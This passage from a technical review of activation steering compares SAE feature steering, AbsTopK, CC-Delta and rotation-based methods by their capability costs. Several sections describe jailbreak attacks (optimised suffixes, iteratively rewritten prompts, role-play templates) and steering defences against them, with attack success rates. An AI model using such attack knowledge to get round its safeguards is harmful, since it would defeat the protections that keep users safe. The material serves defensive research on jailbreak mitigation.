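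| Feature 28305 at 1 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Feature 28305 at 2 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| Feature 28305 at 3 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 60.3% | 7.1% |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 38.9% |

At a refusal rate of 76.5%, steering along feature 28305 lowered the GSM8K score by 2.3 points, while feature 22992 lowered it by 40. The two features differed by only 1.4 points on MMLU, so they would have seemed nearly equal if tested on that benchmark alone. The choice of direction matters, as the single-concept view predicts. But both directions came from the same SAE and the same search, so choosing an SAE feature doesn't guarantee a small capability loss.

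The damage also comes on suddenly. Raising feature 28305 from 2 to 3 increased the refusal rate by 5.7 points and removed almost all of the model's ability to solve maths problems. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' rule that cross-entropy rises with the square of the steering strength, when that strength is small, does not predict a drop this steep.

Low clamps did much less harm. On Phi-3 Mini, the researchers clamped two refusal features to 5 and tested prompts ending in a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to prevent refusal. Clamping cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.8% to 8.0%, while MMLU fell by 4.6 points and GSM8K rose by 1.2. These attacks work by suppressing refusal, so holding the refusal features at a modest level may be enough to stop them. Low clamps would presumably do less against attacks that succeed in other ways. Against an attack that rewrites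 its prompt after each failure, clamping the main feature to 6 cut the success rate only from 91% to 82%.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it, which may differ from what the model writes when an operator amplifies the feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) suggest in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this mismatch is why many attempts at feature steering have failed. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular content in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular content.

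Their test for an output feature takes one pass through the model. They multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that normally turns final activations into token scores, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. These are the words that the feature should promote. They then amplify the feature strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the best-ranked of the 20 tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the output score is the increase that steering causes in

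(1 − r/V) p

One feature in Gemma 2 fired reliably on the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no effect at low strengths and made the model write "school" over and over at higher ones. A feature for hair had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Input features were most common in the first half of the model and output features in the last third. Few features had both high input and high output scores.

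Arad and colleagues were responding to AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025 and in which SAE features did badly. AxBench gives the steered model ordinary instructions and has a judge model rate each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency (f), for following the instruction (i) and for including the target concept (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/f + 1/i + 1/c)

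A reply that gets 0 on any rating scores 0 overall, so a method can't do well by producing the concept in broken text. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues tested them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
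| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered features did about three times as well as those in the original benchmark, but filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. At layer 31, three-quarters of it was present before filtering and so must come from other differences in how the two groups steered. Filtering also appears to remove the concepts whose features fail the test, while the other methods' scores cover every concept.

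Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further by relabelling the features. They ran posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange through Gemma 2 9B and labelled a feature with a tag, such as "baseball", if it fired on most posts with that tag and on few others. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately, whereas by their account Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. On several Stack Exchange forums, feature steering scored about as high as LoRA had in the original benchmark.

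The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because the concepts were new and simpler. Prompting also scored higher on them than on the original concepts, and it still outperformed feature steering. Dropping Arad and colleagues' output score from the selection lowered performance only slightly, so better labels and individual strengths probably account for most of the gain. Sparsity also made little difference.

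In their replies to AxBench, Arad and colleagues report perplexity and AxBench ratings, while Jørgensen and Hansen report only the ratings. Neither paper measures capability with questions that have right and wrong answers. A model could lose most of its ability to do arithmetic and still write fluent, relevant responses to everyday instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and consider it better suited to research than to production.

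Selecting features by their effect doesn't fully prevent capability loss. O'Brien and colleagues chose their refusal feature because amplifying it produced refusals, and steering with it still lowered the model's benchmark scores. An output score measures how effectively a feature steers, so an operator has to measure its side effects separately.

### AbsTopK: features with two ends

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) traces part of the problem to the fact that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK don't allow negative feature values. Many concepts have two ends, such as male and female. An ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for each end, and the directions of the two features can be poorly matched. A mean-difference vector avoids this because adding it steers towards one end and subtracting it steers towards the other.

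Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k values furthest from zero, regardless of sign. In one of their examples, a single feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". An operator can clamp such a feature to a positive or negative value.

They steered two models towards safer answers, at two layers in each model, and measured MMLU and HarmBench scores. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a higher score here means safer behaviour. They added the mean-difference vector to every token and clamped the SAE features. Each cell gives the MMLU score, then the HarmBench score.

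| Method | Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | Qwen3 4B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 77.3 / 17.0 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 52.2 / 19.0 |
| Mean-difference vector | 75.8 / 80.6 | 76.4 / 80.0 | 51.0 / 70.8 | 50.8 / 72.0 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 75.0 / 79.1 | 75.7 / 78.5 | 48.8 / 69.5 | 48.2 / 69.8 |
| TopK SAE | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 48.5 / 70.2 |
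| AbsTopK SAE | 75.9 / 81.3 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 71.7 |

Ordinary SAEs fail this direct test of the single-concept view, scoring lower than the mean-difference vector on both measures in all four cases. On Gemma at layer 16, the JumpReLU SAE lowered MMLU by 4.0 points, compared with 1.4 for plain steering, and changed behaviour slightly less.

AbsTopK roughly matched the mean-difference vector. Its largest advantage on MMLU was 0.3 points, on Gemma at layer 12, where plain steering had lost 1.2 points. That is 25% of the loss, but a single MMLU score has a standard error of about 0.4 points even on the full set of roughly 14,000 questions, and AbsTopK's HarmBench score was also slightly lower. Allowing negative values clearly made AbsTopK better than the other SAEs, but these results don't show that it recovers any of the capability lost to plain steering.

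The table has one setting per method, and plain steering loses at most 1.5 points, so there was little to recover. Zhu and colleagues describe steering the reconstructed activation and don't mention adding the reconstruction error back. If they left it out, poor reconstruction could account for some of the SAEs' losses, and AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs in most of their tests.

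### CC-Delta: many features, chosen by a statistical test

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the single-concept view. Its method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), steers tens or hundreds of features together instead of one or two. It starts from pairs of prompts in which one contains only a harmful request and the other puts the same request inside a jailbreak template, such as instructions to play an unrestricted character.

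CC-Delta ignores the template's own tokens. It compares the features on the words of the request when they stand alone with the features on the same words inside the template, so that differences in the template's style have less influence on the result. For each feature, it then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the value shifts consistently across pairs. It ranks the features that pass by the size of their median shift relative to its spread, and keeps the top n. If Δ holds the average shift of every feature from the jailbreak version back to the plain request, and the mask m selects the top n, the edit is

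h' = h + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ)

This moves a disguised request back towards its undisguised form, which the model's own safety training already handles. It needs no feature for refusal.

Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta with plain steering at the same layer of four models. They measured safety on 12 kinds of jailbreak and utility on MMLU, IFEval and a judge's ratings of fluency. For each method and each limit on utility loss, they chose the safest setting that stayed within the limit on all three utility measures. This comparison is much fairer than one that uses a single strength per method, but it still favors CC-Delta somewhat, because CC-Delta has two settings to tune (the number of features and the strength) and plain steering has only the strength.

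CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and capability than plain steering on all four models. It preserved MMLU, IFEval and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, MMLU on Llama 3.1 8B. It also did better on jailbreaks of kinds missing from its training data, where plain steering caused a severe loss of utility on Llama. The main loss was in instruction following. IFEval scores fell roughly linearly as safety rose, while MMLU scores stayed nearly level on most models over large gains in safety.

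In ablations on Llama, comparing whole prompts instead of matching tokens worsened the trade-off between safety and utility, as did ranking features by the size of their shift without the statistical test. With both parts removed, the method amounted to plain mean-difference steering in the SAE's features, and it produced high safety with very low utility. Results with the same SAE therefore ranged from good to very bad depending on how tokens and features were selected.

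With an ordinary mean-difference vector, token matching no longer improved safety as the strength rose. The selection therefore seems to depend on the SAE, at least on this model, probably because a statistical test can discard individual features but can't easily separate the parts of a single dense vector.

These results are consistent with those of O'Brien and colleagues. Steering strongly along one feature puts the whole push into one direction, which may have its own side effects. CC-Delta spreads the push over many features that all shift for the same reason, so their separate side effects may partly cancel. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found feature steering ineffective because they used only a handful of features. Nobody has yet compared CC-Delta with the best single feature at equal safety.

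### Suppressing a feature works as a gate

When an operator suppresses a feature by clamping it to zero, the formula for clamping becomes

h' = h − zᵢdᵢ

On any token where the feature doesn't fire, zᵢ is zero and the activation stays unchanged. The method therefore behaves like the gated methods described earlier, without a separate gate. If a feature for toxic language never fires on maths problems, suppressing it can't lower a GSM8K score, whatever its direction.

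The encoder does the work of the probe. With a ReLU encoder, the feature's value is

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the encoder's weights for that feature and bᵢ its bias. This is a linear probe with a threshold, and the push grows with the distance past the threshold, much as it does in MERA. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE in similar terms, as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

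Suppressing a sparse-autoencoder feature differs from plain steering in two ways. It uses the feature's direction instead of a mean-difference vector, and it steers only the tokens where the feature is active. If accuracy improves, either difference could be responsible. A fair baseline would subtract the mean-difference vector only when a probe detects the unwanted concept, much as DSAS does.

Zhu and colleagues used a test from SAEBench, a suite for evaluating SAEs, that tries to make a model forget hazardous biology. The test sets selected features to negative values, but only on tokens where they already fire, and it accepts only settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99, presumably as a fraction of the unsteered score. AbsTopK did better than the other SAEs at most of the layers tested. But no version of the test applied the same change to every token, so it can't show whether the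 features' directions or the restriction to tokens where they fire protected MMLU accuracy.

CC-Delta better separates the effect of the steering direction from the effect of gating. Assogba and colleagues show that, because the decoder is linear, CC-Delta's edit reduces to adding one fixed vector to every token. It has no gate, so its advantage over plain steering must come from the direction of that vector. CC-Delta also lowers some features, even on tokens where they are already at zero. Stopping at zero would turn that part of the method into a gate and might preserve more accuracy on ordinary inputs.

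Amplification can't use the same method directly, because the operator usually wants to amplify a feature where it isn't active. O'Brien and colleagues tried a compromise, multiplying the refusal feature's value instead of fixing it. This would leave the model unchanged wherever the value is zero, but they multiplied the raw value, before the SAE discards small entries, and the raw value was seldom exactly zero. Multiplying by 100 left the benchmark scores intact, but MMLU fell sharply once the factor passed 500. For example, a factor of 500 turns a negligible raw value of 0.02 into 10, the same value as the clamp that had lowered MMLU by 10 points.

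They also tried an explicit condition, as in CAST. A separate classifier judged each prompt, and safe prompts bypassed the SAE. This removed much of the loss on ordinary inputs without changing the feature's direction. The classifier missed some unsafe prompts, so refusals of unsafe prompts rose by 27.6 points instead of 37.7, and the method kept 73% of the target shift.

A feature used as a gate can also miss inputs. If one concept always implies another, an SAE can activate fewer features by merging them, which researchers call feature absorption. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an SAE has a feature for words that start with a certain letter, but it may fold that information into a feature for one particular word. The letter feature then fails to activate on that word. A toxicity feature with similar gaps would let some toxic text through, however strongly the operator clamped it.

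## Whether the norm or the angle causes the loss

Adding a steering vector turns an activation and usually increases its norm, so either change could cause the loss of accuracy. Most comparisons of addition with rotation don't separate these effects, because the two methods also turn the activation by different amounts. Aparin and Gaintseva compared the two methods at the same angle, so that only the norm differed.

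### Splitting an activation into length and angle

Let r be the norm of an activation h, v̂ the steering direction with length 1, and c the concept score, which is the cosine between h and v̂. The part of h that doesn't lie along v̂ points in some perpendicular direction ŵ, also of length 1. Then

h = r(c v̂ + √(1 − c²) ŵ)

The first term is the concept part. The second, the unrelated part, holds everything else the model has computed about that token. To reach a target score γ without changing the norm, a method can replace c with γ:

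h' = r(γ v̂ + √(1 − γ²) ŵ)

I.e. the activation rotates towards v̂ until its concept score is γ. Addition can reach the same score if it uses a different strength for each token:

α = r[γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c]

Addition doesn't change the component of the activation perpendicular to v̂, so the norm must change by a factor of √[(1 − c²) / (1 − γ²)]. For an activation that starts perpendicular to v̂, the factor is 1.05 at a score of 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7.

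Aparin and Gaintseva tested six methods, which differ in whether they keep the norm and whether they give every token the same concept score.

| Method | Edit | Keeps the norm | Same score at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | Adds the same vector to every token | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | Adds the same vector, then restores the norm | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Adds as much of v̂ as each token needs | No | Yes |
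| Matched rotation | Rotates each token to the target score | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Rotates every token by the same angle | Yes | No |
| Scaled rotation | Rotates to the target score, then multiplies the norm by β | Only at β = 1 | Yes |

Matched rotation resembles Spherical Steering without its gate. For the three methods that can't set the score at each token, the researchers searched for the strength at which the average score reached the target.

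They ran these methods on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering at a single layer three-quarters of the way through each model. They steered towards truthfulness on TruthfulQA, positive sentiment on two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), and non-toxic continuations of online comments from CivilComments. Every method used the same mean-difference vector, computed from 256 pairs of examples. They tested concept scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A score of 0.7 turns an activation that is perpendicular to the vector by about 44 degrees.

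### What the next layer reads

If an activation of length 10 is at right angles to the concept, adding a push of 10 along v̂ increases its length to √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 and its concept score to 10/14.1 = 0.71. Restoring the length to 10 multiplies both the concept part and the unrelated part by 0.71, so the unrelated part shrinks from 10 to 7.1.

| | Unsteered | Addition | Addition, then rescaling |
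|---|---|---|---|
| Concept part | 0 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Unrelated part | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Norm | 10 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Concept score | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The next step of the model computes the same output whether or not the steered activation is rescaled, because normalisation removes the difference in length. The loss of unrelated content from rescaling therefore doesn't affect that step.

The longer activation and the rescaled one give later steps different inputs once the model adds that output to the residual stream. If the output has length 5 and is perpendicular to both parts, it turns the longer activation by 19 degrees and the rescaled one by 27 degrees. The unrelated part is twice as long as the new output in the longer activation, as it would be without steering, but only 1.4 times as long in the rescaled one.

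When steering increases an activation's norm, the outputs that later layers add to it have less relative effect. This could help if the steered activation is so unusual that later layers produce bad outputs, but it could hurt if their outputs are still useful.

The concept scores also no longer match exactly. After the addition of length 5, the score is 0.67 in the longer version and 0.63 in the rescaled one. This is one reason methods matched on angle can still differ in target shift.

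### The concept is in the direction

Advocates of rotation assume that the norm carries no information about the behaviour. To test this, Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes on the full activation, on the activation rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. These are four of their 28 combinations of model and dataset:

| Model and dataset | Full activation | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
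| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SST-2 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, CivilComments | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, IMDB | 91.2% | 91.0% | 52.4% |

The assumption holds for these concepts. Removing the norm never changed the probes' accuracy by more than one percentage point. Probes that used only the norm scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and their best result was the 57.9% in the table.

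Across inputs, the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token was 6% to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma, whose layers also normalise their outputs. Norm-only probes did no better on Gemma, so even large variation in the norm can be unrelated to the concept.

A probe can show where information is, but not what happens when someone changes it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the directions that best detected a behaviour were not the ones that steered it best. Where the comparison was possible, this remained true after the researchers replaced addition with a gated rotation. The norm could therefore be useless for detecting a concept and still strongly affect whether the model can write sensible text.

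### What happens when only the norm changes

Matched addition and matched rotation give each token the same direction, but only rotation keeps the norm fixed, so comparing them isolates the effect of the norm. The two methods performed about equally at low concept scores. At high scores, matched rotation raised perplexity far more and usually lowered MMLU accuracy more, while both methods shifted the target behaviour by similar amounts on average.

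Scaled rotation tests the same thing in finer steps. Each cell below gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered value, followed by the change in task score in percentage points, averaged over the models and datasets.

| Concept score | Norm × 0.9 | Norm unchanged | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 / +2.03 | 1.10 / +1.59 | 1.11 / +1.15 | 1.12 / +0.84 |
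| 0.3 | 1.76 / +6.53 | 1.71 / +6.03 | 1.69 / +6.20 | 1.69 / +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 / +6.65 | 7.98 / +6.72 | 6.88 / +7.10 | 6.21 / +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 / +2.34 | 151.8 / +3.45 | 107.2 / +3.94 | 83.5 / +4.83 |

At a score of 0.7, increasing the norm by a fifth cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. Task scores differed by at most 2.5 points across the four norms. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the behaviour and the norm controls stability, and that steering should have a separate setting for each.

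The factor of 1.8 is of limited practical use because it compares two models that both write very badly. Even the lower perplexity is 83.5 times the normal value. There is also no reason to steer that hard, because the task gain is smaller at 0.7 than at 0.3. At 0.3, where steering achieves most of the available gain, a larger norm lowers perplexity by only about 1%.

Most of the damage comes from the angle. Matched rotation at a score of 0.7 raises cross-entropy by roughly ln 151.8 = 5.0, and the larger norm reduces the rise to ln 83.5 = 4.4, or by about 12%. These figures are approximate because they take logarithms of averages. The reduction is also 12% at a score of 0.5, but 2% at 0.3. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, benefits more at the moderate score of 0.3, where its perplexity fell from 1.96 to 1.78 times its normal value, which is about 14% of the rise in cross-entropy.

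The largest norm tested was 1.2 times the original, and at high scores perplexity was still falling at that point. A larger norm might lower it somewhat further, although each increase helped less than the one before.

Another of their experiments kept the norm and the concept score fixed and changed only the direction of the part of the activation unrelated to the concept. Turning this part by about 11 degrees raised perplexity by 22% to 23% and lowered MMLU by 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with matched rotation. The harm was greatest when they turned it towards directions in which activations normally vary a lot, which raised perplexity by 32% to 43%. An edit can therefore reduce capability without changing the norm or adding more of the concept, which fits the view that disturbing unrelated information causes much of the capability loss.

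The 300-question MMLU test can detect the large losses at high scores, but it could easily miss a loss of a point or two at 0.3, where an operator would want to work. The researchers used one random seed, one layer per model and one way of making the steering vector. Their counts of which norm did best add up to 70 runs, but seven models, four datasets and two data splits make only 56. The trend at 0.7 probably still holds, since the largest norm gave the lowest perplexity in every run they counted.

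### Why rescaling matters for one pair of methods and not the other

In the paper, plain steering and rescaled addition had similar perplexity and task scores at most strengths. This is puzzling because both methods also point a given token in the same direction and differ only in the norm, so if a larger norm protects the model, plain steering should do clearly better at high scores.

In the worked example, plain steering and matched addition make the same edit to the activation, and so do rescaled addition and matched rotation. If every token were like this one, rescaling would have the same effect whether we compared plain steering with rescaled addition or matched addition with matched rotation. The explanation for the conflicting results must therefore involve tokens on which a fixed push and a matched push differ, or a difference in actual steering strength between the two comparisons.

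Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a larger norm gives the activation more capacity to hold other information alongside the concept. But rescaling after plain steering also removes this extra capacity, and it did little harm there. The norm also doesn't change the proportions of concept and unrelated content that the next step receives, so any benefit from a larger norm has to come from its effect on the weight of later additions.

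They also point to how concept scores spread over tokens. Rescaled addition and fixed-angle rotation both keep the norm, but at the same high average score, fixed-angle rotation raised perplexity much more. This shows that it matters which tokens a method turns most, but it doesn't explain why restoring the norm is harmful in only one of the two pairs.

The first token of the text may be the missing part of the explanation. In the Llama and Qwen models, it has a far larger norm than the other tokens and acts as an attention sink, a position that many attention heads give weight to by default. If its norm is 300, plain steering with a fixed push of 10 gives it a concept score of only 0.03. Matched addition has to push it by about 300 to reach a score of 0.71.

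Turning the first token that far could corrupt what later attention steps write to every other token. A larger norm would then protect those tokens by diluting the bad output. Under plain steering the first token hardly turns, so later outputs may stay close to normal, and diluting them would matter less. This would also explain why fixed-angle rotation does so badly, since it turns the first token as far as any other. This is all conjecture, but repeating the matched comparison with the first token left unsteered would be an easy way to check it.

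The choice of datasets may also explain the result. The researchers set the fixed push using activations from the target datasets but measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. If activations are longer on the Wikipedia text, the same push turns them less than its nominal score suggests, which would reduce both the damage and the effect of rescaling. Reporting the concept scores that each method reached on the Wikipedia text would show whether this happened.

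### The claim that an exact norm is essential

Dang and Ngo reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but their ablation compares two formulas that both preserve the norm (see the section on rotation). Vu and Nguyen had already given both formulas and derived one from the other.

Even a sound ablation in that setting might have supported a different conclusion from Aparin and Gaintseva's, because the two experiments have little in common.

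| | Aparin and Gaintseva | Dang and Ngo |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Addition and rotation at the same angle | Rotation by an angle and rotation to an angle |
| Target | Truthfulness, sentiment, toxicity | Refusal |
| Layers | One | All that separate the two classes |
| Strength | Concept scores up to 0.7 | Best angle from the full circle |
| Place of the edit | Residual stream | Apparently after normalisation |
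| Outcome | Task score, perplexity, MMLU | Target score and refusals |

Where a method edits the activations may matter most, because nothing rescales them if the edit comes after normalisation. An attention head compares tokens by multiplying two vectors that both scale with its input, so making every input 1.41 times longer doubles the attention scores and concentrates the head on fewer tokens. Keeping the norm exact could well be important for edits after normalisation but not for edits to the residual stream.

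The number of layers could matter too. Plain steering at several layers adds vectors that point in much the same direction, so their lengths add up. Ten vectors of length 10 in the same direction sum to a vector of length 100, which more than doubles the norm of a perpendicular activation of length 50. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one layer, so their results tell us little about increases of that size.

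Three other comparisons seem to favour rotation, but none compares the methods at equal angles. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, which steers Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful answers, reports the most striking result. Replacing spherical geometry with straight-line geometry cut GSM8K accuracy from 49.5% to 15.1%, against 48.7% without steering. However, the replacement changed the gate as well as the edit, and the new gate held back steering much less on unfamiliar inputs. The maths score may have fallen because the method steered much more strongly on maths problems.

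*GGSS* (2026) comes closer to a fair test, because it changes the geometry while holding the gate fixed. It concerns social bias in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Rotation and addition didn't differ reliably in models with about 4 and 7 billion parameters. In a 12-billion-parameter model, rotation reduced bias significantly more than addition did. Addition also lowered that model's score on MM-Star, a general test of image understanding, by 6.3 points, while rotation didn't lower it. But every variant used the same strength setting, which can turn an activation by different amounts under addition and rotation.

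At the highest strength in the 12-billion-parameter model, the study also tried addition followed by rescaling to restore the norm, and 72 of 80 answers were unreadable. Without rescaling, the answers were readable, but bias rose to about nine times its unsteered level. Restoring the norm therefore didn't make addition safe, and at this strength it may have made things worse, as it did in Aparin and Gaintseva's matched tests.

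*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) tested steering against several categories of harm at once and found that a rotation defended against harmful prompts better than a matched addition. The two edits moved the activations in different patterns and also left them with different norms, so the advantage may come from the direction of the movement rather than the norm.

An experiment could test this by steering refusal at the layers Selective Steering picks, keeping each token's direction the same across runs and varying only its final norm, from perhaps 0.8 to 1.4 times the original. One set of runs would steer the residual stream, and another would steer after normalisation. Accuracy on the full MMLU and GSM8K would then be compared across norms for runs that shift refusal equally far. If an exact norm is essential, accuracy should peak sharply at 1.0. If Aparin and Gaintseva's result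 carries over, accuracy on the residual stream should barely change with the norm at moderate steering strengths, and larger norms should do better only when steering is strong.

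## Whether accuracy survives while steering is active

Aparin and Gaintseva left steering switched on while their models answered exam questions. Gated methods are seldom tested this way, so their benchmark scores are weak evidence of how accurate replies are when the gate does apply steering.

Accuracy during steering hardly matters for some target behaviors, such as refusing to help with a weapon, because the model doesn't have to do anything difficult in the same reply. It matters more when the behavior has to continue while the model calculates, reasons or searches a long document.

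### Targets that are always on

An operator who steers a model towards honesty also wants honest answers to tax questions, and the sums in those answers have to be right. A persona, such as a patient tutor, has to last through the whole maths lesson. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes steering towards a user's values. It uses one steering vector for each basic human value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security or tradition, and adds the vectors for the chosen values while the model writes.

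A gate can't help much when the steering target is a persona or a set of values, as with the cheerful tone in the opening section. If the gate stays shut on hard questions to protect accuracy, the model drops them on those questions.

### What a value vector costs without its gate

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Controlled Value Vector Activation (ConVA). For each of Schwartz's ten values, they trained linear probes on pairs of short texts that differ in the value but share their setting. Without this matching, the security examples were full of words like "digital" and "financial", and the vector picked up those topics as well.

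ConVA adds the smallest steering vector that raises the probe's estimate to a chosen level, which is MERA's rule with the sign reversed. It steers most layers, skipping the last five and any where the probe is unreliable. It steers only if a separate classifier first identifies the prompt as concerning values.

Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat on four MMLU subjects that they considered unrelated to the values. The model scored 47.6% without steering, 45.5% with ConVA, and 27.2% with ConVA's gate removed, which is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The gate therefore prevented about 90% of the loss, but only by keeping steering off.

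The 27.2% figure is more relevant when a user asks whether to pay off a mortgage or invest the money. That question concerns security, so the gate should open, and the model would have to compare interest rates while steered. The loss might be smaller than on the exam, because text about security may already be closer to the target and need less steering. Jin and colleagues didn't test questions that combine a value such as security with a calculation.

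Fluency doesn't show whether this kind of damage has occurred. For every value, at least 97% of ConVA's replies to value questions, for which the gate should be open, were fluent. Three human raters found that ConVA put the target value first in 79% to 87% of replies, compared with 47% to 52% for plain steering.

Steering towards several values at once changes the activations more than steering towards one. The sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length is √3, or about 1.7, times as long as each vector. Jin and colleagues found that related values have similar vectors, so the sum for three related values would be closer to three times as long.

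### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) applies steering to character traits such as sycophancy. Later results on personas look better than those from ConVA without its gate. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that MMLU scores stayed close to their unsteered level in two 8-billion-parameter models, and that ARC-Challenge scores varied slightly with the trait.

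A stable benchmark score is evidence that steering preserves accuracy only if the method was steering during the test. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a method that predicts a strength for each trait from the input. It preserved MMLU scores across three model families, but the strengths it predicted on MMLU were close to zero. That is sensible for a gate, but the result doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose if it had to keep the personality while answering.

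*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) provides a clearer test, because the steering was active during the exam itself. The method pushed the model towards or away from certain reasoning personas, such as an interpreter, in particular paragraphs of its answer. These are the scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% |
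| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

Active steering can evidently preserve accuracy or even raise it. But this steering was meant to improve reasoning, so the three gains don't show that an arbitrary persona would be harmless. The same method also lowered the fourth model's accuracy by 14.5 points. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) also found that a persona's effect depends strongly on the task.

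*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering only the attention heads responsible for a persona's style generally degraded MMLU, IFEval and perplexity less than broader steering did. For harmful traits, broader steering sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering only those heads, perhaps because such traits involve more than style.

### How steering moves attention

These results show that active steering can cause small or severe losses in accuracy, but they don't explain why. Luo and colleagues propose a mechanism for one type of steering, in which the operator adds the vector inside the attention step.

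An attention step consists of many heads working in parallel. In each head, the token that the model is processing has a query q, and every token it can look back at has a key kⱼ and a value. The head scores each token by how well its key matches the query:

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of coordinates in a query. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, with token j's weight proportional to exp(sⱼ). The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

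Query-space steering adds αr to the query, where r is a steering vector computed from queries. The new score is

s'ⱼ = (q + αr)·kⱼ / √d = sⱼ + α r·kⱼ / √d

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights, so only differences between tokens matter. Steering changes the gap between the scores of tokens j and i by

α r·(kⱼ − kᵢ) / √d

Attention therefore shifts unless r is perpendicular to the differences between keys.

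Luo and colleagues found that, on ordinary tasks, a small share of tokens receives most of a head's attention. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. They call the smallest set of tokens that reaches 80% the focus set, and the remaining tokens the tail. The focus set stayed small as texts grew from about 100 to 360 tokens.

A small change in scores can move much of this attention. When the focus set holds 80% of the attention, its odds against the tail are 4 to 1. If steering lowers all the focus tokens' scores by 1 relative to the tail, the odds fall to 4/e, or 1.47 to 1, and the focus set's share drops to 60%. A fall of 2 leaves it with 35%. A rise of 1 increases the share only to 92%, so if rises and falls of the same size are equally likely, the share still drops on average.

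Luo and colleagues measured the shift by applying a power-seeking vector at strength 4 to ordinary prompts. They counted each head at each generated token as one case. The focus set lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10%. The losses were about as common on prompts related to power-seeking.

### The missing price of a pizza

In the pizza problem from the opening section, the cost is $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip of one-fifth. The unsteered model answered $18, whereas the model steered towards power-seeking gave up, stating that the cost was "not provided". In another problem, the steered model correctly used a car's speed of 60 miles per hour to calculate a second car's speed, then stated that the first car's speed was unknown.

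On 100 GSM8K problems, steering at strength 5 reduced accuracy from 75% to 53%. Eleven steered answers wrongly claimed that necessary information was missing, which no unsteered answer did. This mistake would be expected from a model that no longer attends to the numbers in the prompt. Such claims can explain at most about half of the 22-point drop, but failing to attend to the numbers may also cause less obvious errors, such as using the wrong one.

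### Why blocking every shift doesn't work

A query affects the output only through the attention weights, so adding r to a query does nothing if it leaves those weights unchanged. This happens when r is exactly perpendicular to every difference between a key and the average key.

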